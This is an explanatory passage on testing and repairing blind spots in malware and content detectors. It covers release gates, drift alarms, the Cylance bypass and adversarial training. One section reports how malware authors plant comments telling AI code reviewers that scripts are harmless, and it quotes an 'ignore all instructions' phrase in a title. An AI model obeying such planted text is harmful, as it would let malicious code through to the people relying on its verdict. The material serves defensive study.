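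ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so the proportion of malicious files does not affect it. The detector ranked the two files wrongly in 0.3% of pairs from the ordinary set and 4.6% of pairs from the challenge set, about fifteen times as often. For PDFs, the figure was 22%. This confirms that the challenge files are much harder. However, Joyce and colleagues consider ROC AUC a poor guide here because harmless files so outnumber malicious ones. The challenge set's score of 0.9542 is also compatible with almost any detection rate at the 1% threshold.

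The researchers also tested the detector on 2,709 files from 75 malware families that were absent from its training data. Its PR AUC was 0.8992, well above the 0.5722 for the challenge files, even though malware made up less than 1% of this test. The detector therefore had more trouble with malware that had evaded the commercial products than with malware from families it hadn't seen, perhaps because the research model and the products share some blind spots.

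Even the challenge set leaves out the most successful malware, because the researchers could include a file only if scanners eventually caught it. They labelled a file harmless if no product flagged it in the later scan. If a detector correctly flagged malware that every product still missed, they would count that detection as a false alarm.

A developer can build a similar set from harmful inputs that its product let through and that it only learned about later. The set won't give the miss rate on ordinary traffic, but it can show whether a new version catches more of these inputs.

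### A release gate

A release gate is a set of results that a new version must achieve before it ships. The 2020 malware contest set a simple gate for defenders, with requirements for recall, false alarms and time per file. A fuller gate also covers past errors and deliberate evasion. The pass marks below are invented.

| Part of the gate | What the developer runs | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|---|
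| Recall | Harmful inputs newer than the training data, counted overall and by kind | 95% overall, and no kind more than 2 points below the current version |
| False-alarm budget | Recent harmless inputs, at the threshold that customers will use | At most 0.05% |
| Regression set | Past misses and past false alarms that the firm has fixed | All serious errors still fixed, and 99% of the others |
| Repeated search | The same searches, starting inputs and query limits as last time | Evasion rate no higher than the current version's at any budget up to 1,000 queries |

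The acceptable false-alarm rate should depend on how much work false alarms cause. If a service handles a million harmless emails a day and its staff can review 500 false alarms a day, it can tolerate a rate of 0.05%. Joyce and colleagues note that many malware detectors need rates below 0.1%, which requires large test sets.

The gate needs both a minimum recall and a limit on false alarms because a developer can easily improve one by worsening the other. When Kan and colleagues raised the share of malware in Drebin's training data from about 10% to 95%, its misses over four years fell from 13,251 to 5,878, but its false alarms rose from 3,201 to 48,891.

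The regression set checks that old errors have not returned. It is of little use for estimating the overall miss rate, because its inputs come from errors people happened to find, so the rule of three does not apply. If the developer has trained the new version on the same inputs, the model may get a perfect result only because it has memorised them. The set should therefore include related inputs that the developer kept out of training.

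Repeating the same search makes versions comparable, but a developer who tunes every version against it may end up with a detector that resists only that search. Cunningham and colleagues gave a similar warning about relying on synthetic tests. One solution is to keep the fixed search for comparison and add another that the developers have not seen.

Any difference between two versions' test results may be partly due to chance. Suppose the current version catches 95.0% of 3,000 harmful files and the new one catches 94.6%, missing 40 files that the old one caught and catching 28 that it missed. If the versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in seven. The developer should still look at the 40 files before dismissing the result. If 30 of them are spreadsheets of the same kind, the new version has a new blind spot, even though the average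 barely changed.

Repeated attempts also make a release test less reliable. A version that should fail may have a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a team submits twenty such versions and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Using a fresh test set for the final decision removes most of this problem.

Few developers publicly describe the tests a model must pass before release, and the available accounts are self-reported and give no results. *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a SecWest conference abstract by Rajesh Khanna Bolloju, outlines the process for a classifier his team built to screen prompts to language models. The team runs programs that continually invent new attacks against the live classifier, and it ships a retrained version only if recall holds and false alarms stay within a set limit. According to the abstract, the attacks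 reveal confident misses and wrongly blocked prompts that the team's ordinary metrics hide, but they also produce so many reported errors that sorting the real ones from the false ones is itself a problem.

Abnormal AI, which sells email security, describes a similar practice in *We Attack Our Own Models First* (2026). By its own account, its engineers spend weeks trying to defeat a detection model before release, for example by writing variants of an attack that score just under the threshold. The company has an interest in appearing thorough, and it does not report how many blind spots the engineers find or what result would stop a release.

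A firm may sometimes be right to release a new version that has failed a gate. If criminals are exploiting a blind spot that only the new version fixes, a slight rise in false alarms may do less harm than keeping the old version. The firm should decide in advance who can approve such an exception and how long it can last.

### What standards and law ask for

US guidance and EU law both address evasion, but neither specifies how many tests a developer should run or what miss rate to reach. NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, defines attacks and describes defences. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations evaluate and document the security and resilience of their AI systems. It covers AI in general, so a firm can apply it to a malware scanner. MITRE ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, is a public catalogue of the methods that attackers use against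 AI systems, including evasion. Security teams can use it as a checklist of attacks to try, but it doesn't set a pass mark.

The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 15* requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Developers must state the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against inputs designed to make the model err. The European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring these qualities.

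The article treats errors and faults separately from attacks by outsiders. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes a roughly matching distinction in the research literature between robustness to natural changes in the data and robustness to deliberate manipulation. A developer who had to comply would therefore need evidence of both kinds of robustness, such as results from a time-ordered test and an evasion search.

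Most security detectors probably do not have to comply. An AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of critical infrastructure, but components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" do not qualify, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*. The draft guidance in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of a system that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks for intrusions and malware. That system is not high-risk, partly because it operates separately from the systems that control the grid. A detector of anomalies in the grid's own operation can be high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns. Because the exemption covers only components used "solely" for cybersecurity, a firm whose detector also has a safety function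 should not rely on it.

This reading could change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The high-risk rules are also not yet in force. According to the law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the new starting dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for products under EU safety legislation. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites the late arrival of technical standards among its reasons for the delay. It also narrows the definition of a safety component to systems meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.

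The same regulation may affect some detectors indirectly. It bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, if this result is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Its introductory recitals list content classifiers and filters as possible safeguards, and treat safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. The provider of an image generator that depends on a filter would so have reason to keep the results of evasion tests, although the filter alone would not be a high-risk system.

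## How are blind spots found after release?

Before release, developers test a detector on inputs they have collected or made. In use, the detector receives inputs that nobody tested, and the developers hear about only some of its errors. False alarms soon come to light because people complain when a filter blocks a harmless email or an antivirus product deletes a harmless program. Misses usually bring no complaint because nobody looks again at an input that has passed as harmless. If the input does damage, the victim may not notice or may not know which file or message caused it.

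This lopsided feedback can also create blind spots. A developer who hears mostly about false alarms will tend to raise the threshold or exempt the programs customers complain about, and will not see any misses that result. Something like this may have happened with the antivirus product Cylance, in which outside researchers found a large blind spot in 2019.

### Random audits

In an audit, people label a random sample of the inputs the detector let through. This is the most direct way to estimate the miss rate on real traffic, and it can reveal kinds of harm that nobody thought to test for.

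Suppose an email filter handles a million messages a day and catches 950 phishing emails. The developer has people check 1,000 of the messages it passes each day, and after 30 days they have found no phishing. By the rule of three, at most 3/30,000, or 0.01%, of the passed messages are phishing, with 95% confidence. That still allows about 100 missed phishing emails a day, so the filter could be missing almost 10% of the phishing it receives.

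As in a test before release, a random sample will probably contain no example of a small blind spot, and checking extra messages near the threshold will mostly find attacks that the detector almost caught. An audit also depends on correct labels, because an analyst who sees nothing wrong with a new kind of malware will confirm the detector's mistake.

### A second detector

A developer can run a second detector on the same traffic, without letting it block anything, and have people check the inputs where the two disagree. If the second detector uses different features or training data, the inputs that only it flags should contain many more of the first detector's misses than a random sample would.

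The overlap between the detectors also gives an estimate of what both have missed. Suppose people confirm that the first detector caught 900 malicious files in a month and the second caught 800, and that 760 files appear in both counts. The second detector has therefore revealed 40 misses by the first. If the two detectors' errors are unrelated, the total number of malicious files is about

caught by the first × caught by the second / caught by both = 900 × 800 / 760 ≈ 947.

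Together the detectors caught 940, so about seven files got past both. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, from the number of animals they catch twice.

But detectors often miss the same things, as the EMBER2024 challenge files and Faulkner and colleagues' tests of safety filters suggested. If there had been another 300 malicious files of a kind neither detector could recognise, the counts would be the same and the estimate would still be seven.

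Disagreements can also take a lot of work to check. If the second detector flags 1% of harmless files and a million harmless files arrive in the month, people have to find the 40 misses among about 10,000 false alarms. They can check only the files with the highest scores, but they will overlook some of the 40.

### Late labels

Some true labels arrive without a search, weeks or months after the detector's verdict. A customer reports a fraud, an investigator traces a break-in to one attachment, or antivirus companies reclassify a file. The developer can use these labels only if it kept the input, its score and the version of the detector that produced the score. Privacy rules may forbid this, for example when an AI service has promised not to inspect customers' prompts.

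An incident is good evidence that a detector missed something, because the harm has already happened, but incidents are a biased sample. Victims notice ransomware quickly because it locks their files, while a program that quietly copies documents may go unnoticed for years. Antivirus verdicts that later change cover more files, but only those that some product now detects. By the time these verdicts settle, attackers may have moved on.

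### How Transcend flags unfamiliar files

A drift alarm is a program that warns when incoming inputs no longer resemble the training data, and it does not need labels for those inputs. Time-ordered testing before release shows how fast a detector is likely to become less accurate, and a drift alarm is meant to show when this is happening after release.

The simplest alarm tracks the share of inputs that the detector flags. If that share halves, there may be less malware, or the detector may be missing more of it, and you can't tell which from the share alone. More complex alarms assess each file separately.

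A detector's own score isn't enough to find its blind spots. Yang, Guo and colleagues explain in *CADE* that a classifier's probabilities usually add up to 1 across the classes it knows. A file that resembles neither the known malware nor the known harmless software can therefore still get 0.99 for "harmless".

Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017), in *Transcend*, proposed comparing each new file with the training files of the class the detector has put it in. Their aim was to recognise an ageing detector before it began to make consistently bad decisions. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, set out the theory behind the method and built a faster version, Transcendent. For a file that the detector has labelled harmless, the method works like this:

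1. The developer chooses a nonconformity measure, a number that says how unlike the rest of a class a file is. One example is the file's distance from the average of the class.
2. The program calculates this number for the harmless training files, leaving each file out of the class while measuring it, and then for the new file.
3. It finds the share of harmless training files that are at least as unusual as the new one. This share is a p-value, and because it belongs to the predicted class, it is also the file's credibility.
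4. It calculates a p-value for the malware class in the same way. One minus this number is the file's "confidence", which here has nothing to do with the detector's score.
5. If the credibility is below a threshold set for the predicted class, the program rejects the verdict and puts the file in quarantine for an analyst. Some versions also require a minimum confidence.

Suppose 50 of 10,000 harmless training files are at least as unusual as the new file, so its credibility is 0.5%. Only 20 of 10,000 malware files are as unlike the rest of the malware as the new file is, so its confidence is 99.8%. The high confidence means the file does not look like known malware, and the low credibility means it does not look like known harmless software either. If the credibility threshold is 1%, the file goes to an analyst.

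The threshold also sets the analysts' workload. If harmless files have not changed since training, about 1% of them will have a credibility below 1%, because that is how the p-value is defined. A service that receives a million harmless files a day would quarantine about 10,000 of them even without drift. A steady rise above that level is a sign of drift, but few firms could inspect every quarantined file.

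Barbero and colleagues say that the original Transcend needed too much computation for practical use and that its first tests were biased. They report that their version outperformed earlier methods on Android apps from 2014 to 2019. It still depends on the choice of nonconformity measure, because a poor measure won't separate wrong verdicts from right ones.

### How CADE learns a measure of distance

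Ordinary distances are little help in comparing files with thousands of features, because almost every file is far from every other. CADE, from 2021, therefore uses the labels in the training data to learn its own measure of distance.

It trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a long list of numbers into a short one and then tries to rebuild the original. In the Android experiment, the network compressed 1,340 features to seven numbers. Besides the penalty for poor rebuilding, training adds a penalty for each pair of files that depends on the distance *d* between their short lists:

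- *d*², if the files belong to the same class
- (*m* − *d*)², if they belong to different classes and *d* is less than a set distance *m*

Training thus pulls files of one class together and pushes different classes apart. The program then finds the centre of each class and the median distance *d̃* of the training files from that centre. It also measures how much those distances typically vary around the median, a figure called the median absolute deviation (MAD). A new file at distance *d* from the centre gets the score

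|*d* − *d̃*| / MAD

for each class, and CADE calls it a drifting file if even its lowest score is above 3.5. Because each class has its own MAD, a class of varied files tolerates larger distances than a uniform one.

For example, suppose the harmless class has a median distance of 2 and a MAD of 1, and the malware class has a median of 1 and a MAD of 0.5. A file at distance 8 from the harmless centre and 5 from the malware centre scores 6 for the harmless class and 8 for the malware class. The lower score is 6, so the file is drifting. CADE ranks drifting files by their distance from the nearest centre so that analysts can start with the farthest.

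The program also helps the analyst see what is strange about a file. It swaps some of the file's features for those of a typical member of the nearest class and searches for a small set of swaps that brings the file much closer to that class. For one Android file from a family missing from the training data, it picked out 42 of more than 1,000 features. Many of these concerned text messages, which is consistent with outside reports that this family signs victims up for paid messaging services.

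In the main Android test, Yang, Guo and colleagues removed each of eight malware families in turn from the training data and checked whether each method picked out its members. CADE's average F1 was 0.96 and Transcend's was 0.80. They also tested CADE on a security company's collection of Windows malware. After training on ten families, it identified members of 153 of 160 new families, with an F1 of 0.95. With 15 training families, the F1 fell to 0.87, mainly because new variants of known families looked more unusual than some of the new families.

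These collections contained only malware, so the tests show that CADE can tell new malware families from old ones, but not how many odd harmless programs an analyst would have to check to find the new families. In a shorter test that included harmless apps, the researchers used CADE and Transcend to select 150 files each for labelling and retraining. The detector's F1 on newer apps rose from 0.70 to 0.92 with the files selected using CADE, and to 0.76 with those selected using Transcend.

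### What drift alarms miss

A drift alarm flags unfamiliar inputs, but the inputs a detector misses may look familiar. Barbero and colleagues describe a new malware family whose features are indistinguishable from those of harmless apps. The detector will misclassify it, and an alarm that uses the same features can't flag it. A blind spot that existed from the start may also involve no drift.

An alarm may also miss changes in the patterns the detector depends on. *Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024), which presents a rival method, makes this criticism of CADE, whose network is separate from the detector. The paper also points out that many such alarms need continued access to the training data, which is awkward for a product that runs on customers' machines.

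Attackers can try to evade the detector and the drift alarm together. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) simulated a defender who inspects the 500 most drifted files in a month. To succeed, an altered malware file had to evade the detector and stay out of those 500. The attacker knew 10% of the training data and used it to build substitute models.

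Large changes got at least 94% of the malware past the detector alone, but they often made attacks on the detector and CADE together less successful. CADE measures how far a file is from the centre of the harmless class, and a heavily altered file can land on the harmless side but far beyond any ordinary harmless file. One version of Transcendent instead measures the distance from the boundary between the classes. Such a file is far from that boundary, so this version treats it as a typical harmless file.

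The researchers edited feature lists instead of building working files, and they assumed an attacker could add any Android feature, so real attackers would have a harder time. On the other hand, the simulated analysts inspected about 8% of a month's Windows files and 12% of its Android apps. At a million files a day, 500 inspections a month would cover less than 0.002% of the files, and an altered file would have to look very strange to be inspected.

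An attacker can also target the next version of the alarm, because developers often retrain on the files that an alarm picks out, and some of those files come from platforms where anyone can upload. Yang, Lie and Papernot simulated an attacker who uploads harmless files containing a chosen pattern, so that the retrained models learn to treat the pattern as a sign that a file is harmless. Uploading more of these files did not always help the attacker, because alarms built on CADE's kind of network sometimes learned to place files with the pattern further from the harmless centre, which made them easier to notice.

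### The Cylance case

Audits, second detectors, late labels and drift alarms all rely on the inputs that arrive, so they can't find a blind spot that no attacker has used yet. Outsiders who probe the product can find it first, as a small security firm in Sydney did in 2019.

Skylight Cyber chose CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs, because it was well known and publicly available. The firm's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) recounts that the researchers ran the product's scoring on their own computer, so Cylance would have had little chance of noticing the probing. They could see each file's score, from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most harmless), and work out much of how the product calculated it from about 7,000 features.

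They also found a list of a few dozen kinds of program for which the product could overrule the model. They guessed that the company had added the list to correct earlier errors and later retrained the model on the same programs. If so, the model might have learned to give too much weight to those programs' features. The researchers added some features of one harmless program on the list, an online game, to malicious files. The score of one hacking tool went from −852 to 999.

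Skylight published its findings on 18 July 2019 without telling the company, by then called BlackBerry Cylance. On 1 August the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes notes on software vulnerabilities, gave its own assessment in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The note includes a much lower success rate from the company's tests.

| Source of the figure | Files tested | Share passed as harmless |
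|---|---|---|
| Skylight Cyber | Ten prominent kinds of malware from May 2019 | 100% |
| Skylight Cyber | 384 malicious files | 88.54% |
| CERT Coordination Center, on the reported bypass | Not stated | About 85% |
| BlackBerry Cylance's internal tests, as reported by CERT Coordination Center | Not stated | 50% |

The rates differ partly because they come from different versions of the same test. Skylight got its 88.54% with a stronger version of the change, and press reports of 83% or 84% for the 384 files probably refer to a weaker one. Ten successes out of ten are also compatible with a true rate as low as 74%. The company's 50% is harder to interpret because nobody has published which files it used or how it altered them. The CERT Coordination Center concluded that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

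BlackBerry Cylance accepted that the weakness was real but denied that it was a "universal bypass". It said the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components "in certain circumstances", and that the product had other defences, such as controls on scripts and memory. Skylight's researchers had anticipated this reply, and report that they ran altered files on machines with the product installed and nothing else stopped them. They don't say how many files they ran or how they set up the product, so their test doesn't show how customers with every defence switched on would have fared.

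The company announced three fixes:

- It added checks to the software that extracts features, so that tampering with them would not affect the score.
- It strengthened the model to detect when certain features had a disproportionate effect.
- It removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

According to the CERT Coordination Center, products that had connected to the company's servers since 21 July should have received the patch automatically. The company was more cautious, saying that it had fixed the scoring on its servers and would update the software on customers' computers over the next few days. On 7 September, Skylight Cyber wrote that the home edition was still vulnerable and that it had been unable to verify the fix in the business edition.

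The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the features that Skylight had used and to make similar ones harder to find. It doubted that the patch had removed the general weakness, because the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. It inferred this from successful attacks on similar neural networks, such as those for face recognition, and acknowledged a lack of public evidence about files. Later researchers' searches against malware detectors support the inference, although they don't show how the patched product would have performed. The center advised customers to add another layer of detection, and developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, reports that Skylight also saw the lack of a second check on the model's verdict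 as a cause of the problem.

### The dispute over disclosure

Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the vendor first and publish once there is a fix. Loeb agreed that Skylight had a point about the product but called Skylight's disclosure "completely irresponsible". BlackBerry Cylance asked researchers to contact it directly in future.

Skylight withheld some details in July. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* says this was to prevent abuse, and a news report in the AI Incident Database adds that the researchers kept the harmless program's name secret to give the company time for a fix. But attackers now knew that such a program existed and that the product gave it special treatment, which narrowed the search considerably. On 7 September, Skylight published the missing details and wrote that the home edition was still vulnerable, which is hard to reconcile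 with its reason for withholding them.

In Skylight's favour, customers learned of the risk at once and the vendor had a fix for its servers within days. Nobody knows whether a private report would have led to a fix as quickly. The usual practice of reporting privately before publishing also assumes that a fix will close the flaw. If fixes can block only particular ways of exploiting a model's weakness, publication may never become safe.

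A bounty gives outsiders a reason to report blind spots privately, but they will mostly look for the kind it pays for. Anthropic's red teamers were looking for a single method that worked on all eight of its questions, so they had less reason to pursue a weakness that affected only one. Outsiders also study the detectors they can access, so a bank's private fraud detector is unlikely to get as much attention as a well-known antivirus product. Someone who finds a blind spot in the bank's detector may prefer to exploit it rather than report it.

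### Language models as malware detectors

Security firms now use language models to read suspicious code, either as the detector or as a second opinion. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), an analysis from Cisco's security research group Talos, describes a weakness called indirect prompt injection, which older detectors don't have. The model receives the analyst's question and the file's contents together as text, so it may follow a sentence in the file that looks like an instruction.

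During routine work in March 2026, for example, analysts at Cloudflare, which runs customers' code on its network, noticed a script with thousands of lines of comments, in several languages, assuring AI reviewers that the code was harmless. Comments are notes for human readers and have no effect when the code runs.

For Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026), published in April, the company tested how well such comments work. It took 100 scripts that its own rules had already blocked as malicious or abusive, about half of them for phishing. A program inserted misleading comments at random points, in varying numbers and in five languages, which gave 23 versions of each script. Seven language models then judged the scripts. Cloudflare does not name them but calls three "frontier" and four, which are faster and cheaper, "non-frontier". The total was 18,400 calls. (Seven models and 23 versions of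 100 scripts would need only 16,100, and Cloudflare doesn't explain the difference.)

| Model | Detected, original scripts | Detected, moderate number of comments | Detected, very large number of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Non-frontier 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Non-frontier 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Non-frontier 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
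| Non-frontier 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

The comments clearly helped the attacker against one model, whose detection rate fell from 90% to 67%. Most of the others detected more of the scripts after the change, apparently because the models treated so many assurances as suspicious. Each figure is based on about 100 scripts, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

The size of the script mattered far more. Before anyone added comments, the models' average detection rate was at least 94% for the 54 smallest scripts and below 18% for the 33 largest. By these figures, the largest third accounted for about four-fifths of all the misses. In the large scripts, a small amount of malicious code sat among long stretches of ordinary library code. Some were too long for a model to read whole, but models also missed malicious code in the part they had read.

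File size also complicates one of Cloudflare's main conclusions, that the comments' share of a file matters more than their number. The same comments take up a smaller share of a large file, and the models missed most large files anyway. When Cloudflare grouped scripts by size, a moderate number of comments changed detection by at most about seven points in either direction.

The study included no harmless scripts, so it gives no false-alarm rates. A model that called everything malicious would have scored 100%, and the best model's 90% on the original scripts may partly reflect a tendency to flag scripts whether or not they are malicious. Cloudflare's existing rules had also caught all of these scripts, so the results do not show whether a language model would find scripts that the rules miss, and finding those is the main reason to run a second detector.

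Some models failed in another way when a script had a very large number of comments, returning garbled text or refusing to answer. A system that blocks a script only after a clear "malicious" verdict would let these scripts through. Cloudflare recommends removing comments before the model reads a script, separating a customer's own code from library code, and asking specific questions, such as whether the script is a phishing page.

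Malware authors have been trying the same idea since at least January 2025. Fetterman describes 84 samples from four malware families, collected up to July 2026. The earliest contained a short note claiming that the program was harmless and needed no analysis. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the identical note in nine other scripts by at least four authors, who seem to have copied it whether or not it worked. The best techniques steered the model's conclusion in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That is too unreliable to depend on, but the text takes almost no effort to add.

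Fetterman argues that defenders should keep using language models and build them into systems that treat any text in a file as evidence and never as an instruction. He adds that defenders can always detect the text because it must be in plain language for a model to read it. Defenders still have to recognise the text, though, and some honest developers also write notes for AI reviewers. Talos finds its samples partly by searching files for such language, so its collection may miss notes that its search terms do not cover.

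## Does retraining on the errors close the blind spot?

A developer who has found a detector's errors will usually add them to the training data with the right labels and train the model again. The new version gets most of them right, but this is little evidence that the blind spot has closed, because a large model can memorise a few hundred examples without changing how it classifies anything else. Suppose a classifier labels white dogs as cats because every dog in its training pictures was black. If the developer adds 50 pictures of white chihuahuas, the model may stop relying on colour, which would fix the cause of the errors, or it may learn only that small white animals with large ears are dogs. It will label white chihuahuas correctly either way, so the developer has to test it on another white breed to find out which has happened.

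### A test of repair

Suppose the firm with the hate filter has 200 confirmed misses and has sorted them by apparent cause into five groups of 40. (The figures are invented.) The developer sets aside 10 pages from each group and retrains on the other 150. The new version catches 147 of those 150, or 98%, but only 35 of the 50 it has not seen, or 70%. The 70% is the better estimate of the share it will catch among new pages of these five kinds.

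To learn whether the repair extends to other kinds of page, the developer retrains the original filter on four of the five groups and tests it on the one left out. She repeats this until she has left out each group once.

| Group left out of retraining | Caught after retraining, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Coded words | 4 |
| Sarcasm | 6 |
| Praise for hateful people | 5 |
| Misspelled slurs | 34 |
| Indirect threats | 31 |

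These numbers need a control, because the old version missed every page in the collection and any retrained version will catch a few of them by luck. Suppose the developer retrains the filter without any of the 200 errors and it catches 20 of them, or about four per group. The results for coded words, sarcasm and praise are then hardly better than luck, but the filter catches most of the misspelled slurs and indirect threats even when it has trained only on the other groups. The firm needs more examples of the first three groups, and it should not expect the retrained filter to handle a sixth kind of hate that nobody has found yet.

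Next, the developer repeats the original search on the new filter with the same query limit, because the 200 pages are errors of the old filter and the new one may have others. She should also run a search that wasn't used to produce the training examples.

Finally, she checks the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic. If the filter now flags 0.3% of harmless pages, up from 0.1%, a firm that handles a million harmless pages a day will have 3,000 daily false alarms instead of 1,000. She should raise the threshold until the rate is back at 0.1% and count the misses again. If most of the improvement disappears, retraining did little more than lowering the old filter's threshold would have done.

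The hate-speech detector of Vidgen and colleagues did worse on texts written by annotators whose work was not in its training data, which is the weakness this test is meant to reveal.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes the search for errors part of the training. McFadden and colleagues give the usual definition, which in words is:

choose the model that minimises the average, over all training files *x*, of the largest loss on any version of *x* in Δ(*x*)

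The loss is a number that grows as the model's verdict gets worse, and Δ(*x*) is the set of altered versions that an attacker is allowed to make. Ordinary training minimises the loss on the unaltered files. Here, a search first looks for the permitted version of each file with the highest loss, and the model then trains on those versions with their correct labels. For software, nobody can calculate that version exactly, so developers use whatever a search program finds. The result depends on how good the search is and which changes Δ(*x*) includes.

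McFadden and colleagues compared two searches as sources of training files: REPLICANT, their own learned policy, and APG, the greedy search of Pierazzi and colleagues. Both had white-box access to seven types of Android malware detector. In each of 15 rounds, they attacked the current detector with one of the searches, added the files that evaded it to the training data, and retrained it. They then attacked the finished detectors with both searches, using malware from the two years after the detectors' training period.

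| Source of the added training files | Evasion rate, REPLICANT | Evasion rate, APG | F1 in the first month | F1 over three years (AUT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nearly 100% | Not given | 0.804 | 0.267 |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% | 0.773 | 0.278 |
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% | 0.748 | 0.295 |

Training on REPLICANT's files also protected the detectors against APG, but training on APG's files gave much less protection against REPLICANT. The difference was clearest for the random forest, a detector that combines many decision trees. After training on APG's files, it missed only 7.8% of the malware that APG altered, but 77.4% of the malware that REPLICANT altered. A developer who reran only the APG search would have concluded that the blind spot was nearly closed.

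The researchers attribute the difference to variety. APG always makes the change that looks best at the moment, so in each round it uses a small selection of the available changes. The REPLICANT files come from a policy that was still learning and trying different changes, and the researchers kept every successful version it produced. Training on these files did not help all the detectors equally. One called HCC still let through 51.2% of APG's files afterward.

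Later rounds also need more search effort. When the researchers gave each round the same search budget, the number of new evasive files they found fell sharply after five rounds. When they doubled the budget every five rounds, they kept finding more. A developer with a fixed budget could easily have taken the drop as a sign that the detector had no weaknesses left.

Training on REPLICANT's files made the detectors less accurate on ordinary files at first. Their average F1 in the first month was 5.6 points lower, and SecSVM's fell from 0.787 to 0.608. Over three years the average was slightly higher than without the training, perhaps because the altered files resembled some later malware. F1 combines misses with false alarms, so these scores do not show how many more harmless apps the detectors flagged after the training. Even a small loss of accuracy can be too much for some products, which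 is partly why Gmail's developers rejected adversarial training.

### Half the changes held back

These searches all altered malware by adding pieces of harmless software from one large collection. To test whether the protection extended to other pieces, McFadden and colleagues repeated the training with only half of the collection. They then attacked the detectors using that half, adding more of the missing pieces in five steps.

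REPLICANT evaded the detectors hardened on its own files 8.7% of the time when it was limited to the half of the collection used in training, and 91.3% of the time when it had the full collection. Against the detectors hardened on APG's files, its evasion rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%.

This is a leave-one-group-out test that holds out changes instead of errors, and the detectors failed it. They had learned to discount particular harmless additions as evidence that an app is safe, but apparently not harmless additions in general. The test is demanding because the attacker has twice as many pieces as the defender knew about. But a real attacker can take pieces from any harmless app, so the defender's list will always be incomplete.

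### New malware families with five known files

A developer may have too few errors to train on, for instance when a new malware family has just appeared. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, tried to make up for the shortage with artificial examples. Each example is a list of 128 numbers like those that the neural network MalConv produces internally when it reads a program. MalConv's last layer can classify these lists directly, so nobody has to build a working program or check that it still does harm.

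The method starts from harmless files. It selects those whose lists are closest to the new family's, and those at the outer edges of the harmless collection. For each of the 128 positions, it then calculates the difference between the average for the family and the average for the selected harmless files. Positions that separate the two groups cleanly get more weight. If **Δ** is the list of weighted differences and **g** is the list of a harmless file, the artificial example is

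**g** + α**Δ**, with α drawn at random between 0.1 and 1.

Suppose there are only two positions, **g** is (1, 2), the differences are (4, 1) and the weights are 1 and 0.2. **Δ** is then (4, 0.2), and with α = 0.5 the artificial example is (3, 2.1). This is halfway from **g** to the malware in the first position, which has the larger weight, and hardly any closer in the second. Training on the example as malware moves the model's boundary towards the harmless files.

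Rullo simulated 57 new malware families. For each one, Rullo trained MalConv on five of the family's files and malware from all the other families, then tested it on the family's ten newest files. MalConv caught all ten in 34 families and missed at least one in the other 23. For each of those 23 families, Rullo then retrained MalConv's last layer with 50 artificial examples.

Retraining raised the number of test files detected from 510 to 558 out of 570. If all 340 files from the 34 families without misses were detected both before and after, detection in the other 23 families rose from 170 to 218 out of 230 files, or from 74% to 95%. But the share of harmless files that the detector flagged also rose, from under 1% to between 1% and 8%, depending on the family. At a million harmless files a day, that is 10,000 to 80,000 false alarms daily.

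Some of the improvement probably comes from a general shift towards labelling more samples "malicious". The retrained versions also caught more malware from families they had not been retrained for. When Rullo replaced a family's **Δ** with that of another random family, the correct **Δ** did better in only 14 of the 23 cases. A comparison at equal false-alarm rates would show how much the artificial examples improve detection beyond what a lower threshold could achieve.

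Rullo also retrained MalConv on real files that 11 search methods had altered to evade it. For most families, this worked about as well as retraining on the artificial examples, though the false alarm rate exceeded 10% for three of them. Running all the searches took 655 minutes per family, whereas the artificial examples took about six. The results depended heavily on which search produced the files. Before retraining, MalConv caught one of the ten test files from the Vflooder family. Retraining on five altered files from one search raised this to ten, while 49 files from another raised it only to four. The 49 files closely resembled one another and the originals. Using 500 artificial examples instead of 50 also did not improve the results further.

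The retrained detectors caught 96% of 1,961 files that the searches had altered to evade the original MalConv. The harder test is a new search against the retrained detectors, and this result does not show how well one would do.

### How far one kind of example carries over

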